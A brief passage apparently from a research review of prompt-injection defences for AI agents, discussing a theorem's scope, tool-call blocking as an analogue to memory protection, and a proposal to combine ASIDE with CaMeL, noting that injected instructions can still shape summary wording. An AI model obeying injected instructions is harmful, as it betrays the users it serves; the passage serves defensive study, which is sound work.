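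Pant and colleagues exclude systems like this from their theorem because software outside the network makes the final decision about each action. Such a system is the closest equivalent to memory protection, since using a tool is a distinct event that software can block. Zverev and colleagues suggest combining ASIDE with CaMeL. A model that follows fewer injected instructions would help most where the outer rules offer no protection, such as in the wording of a summary.
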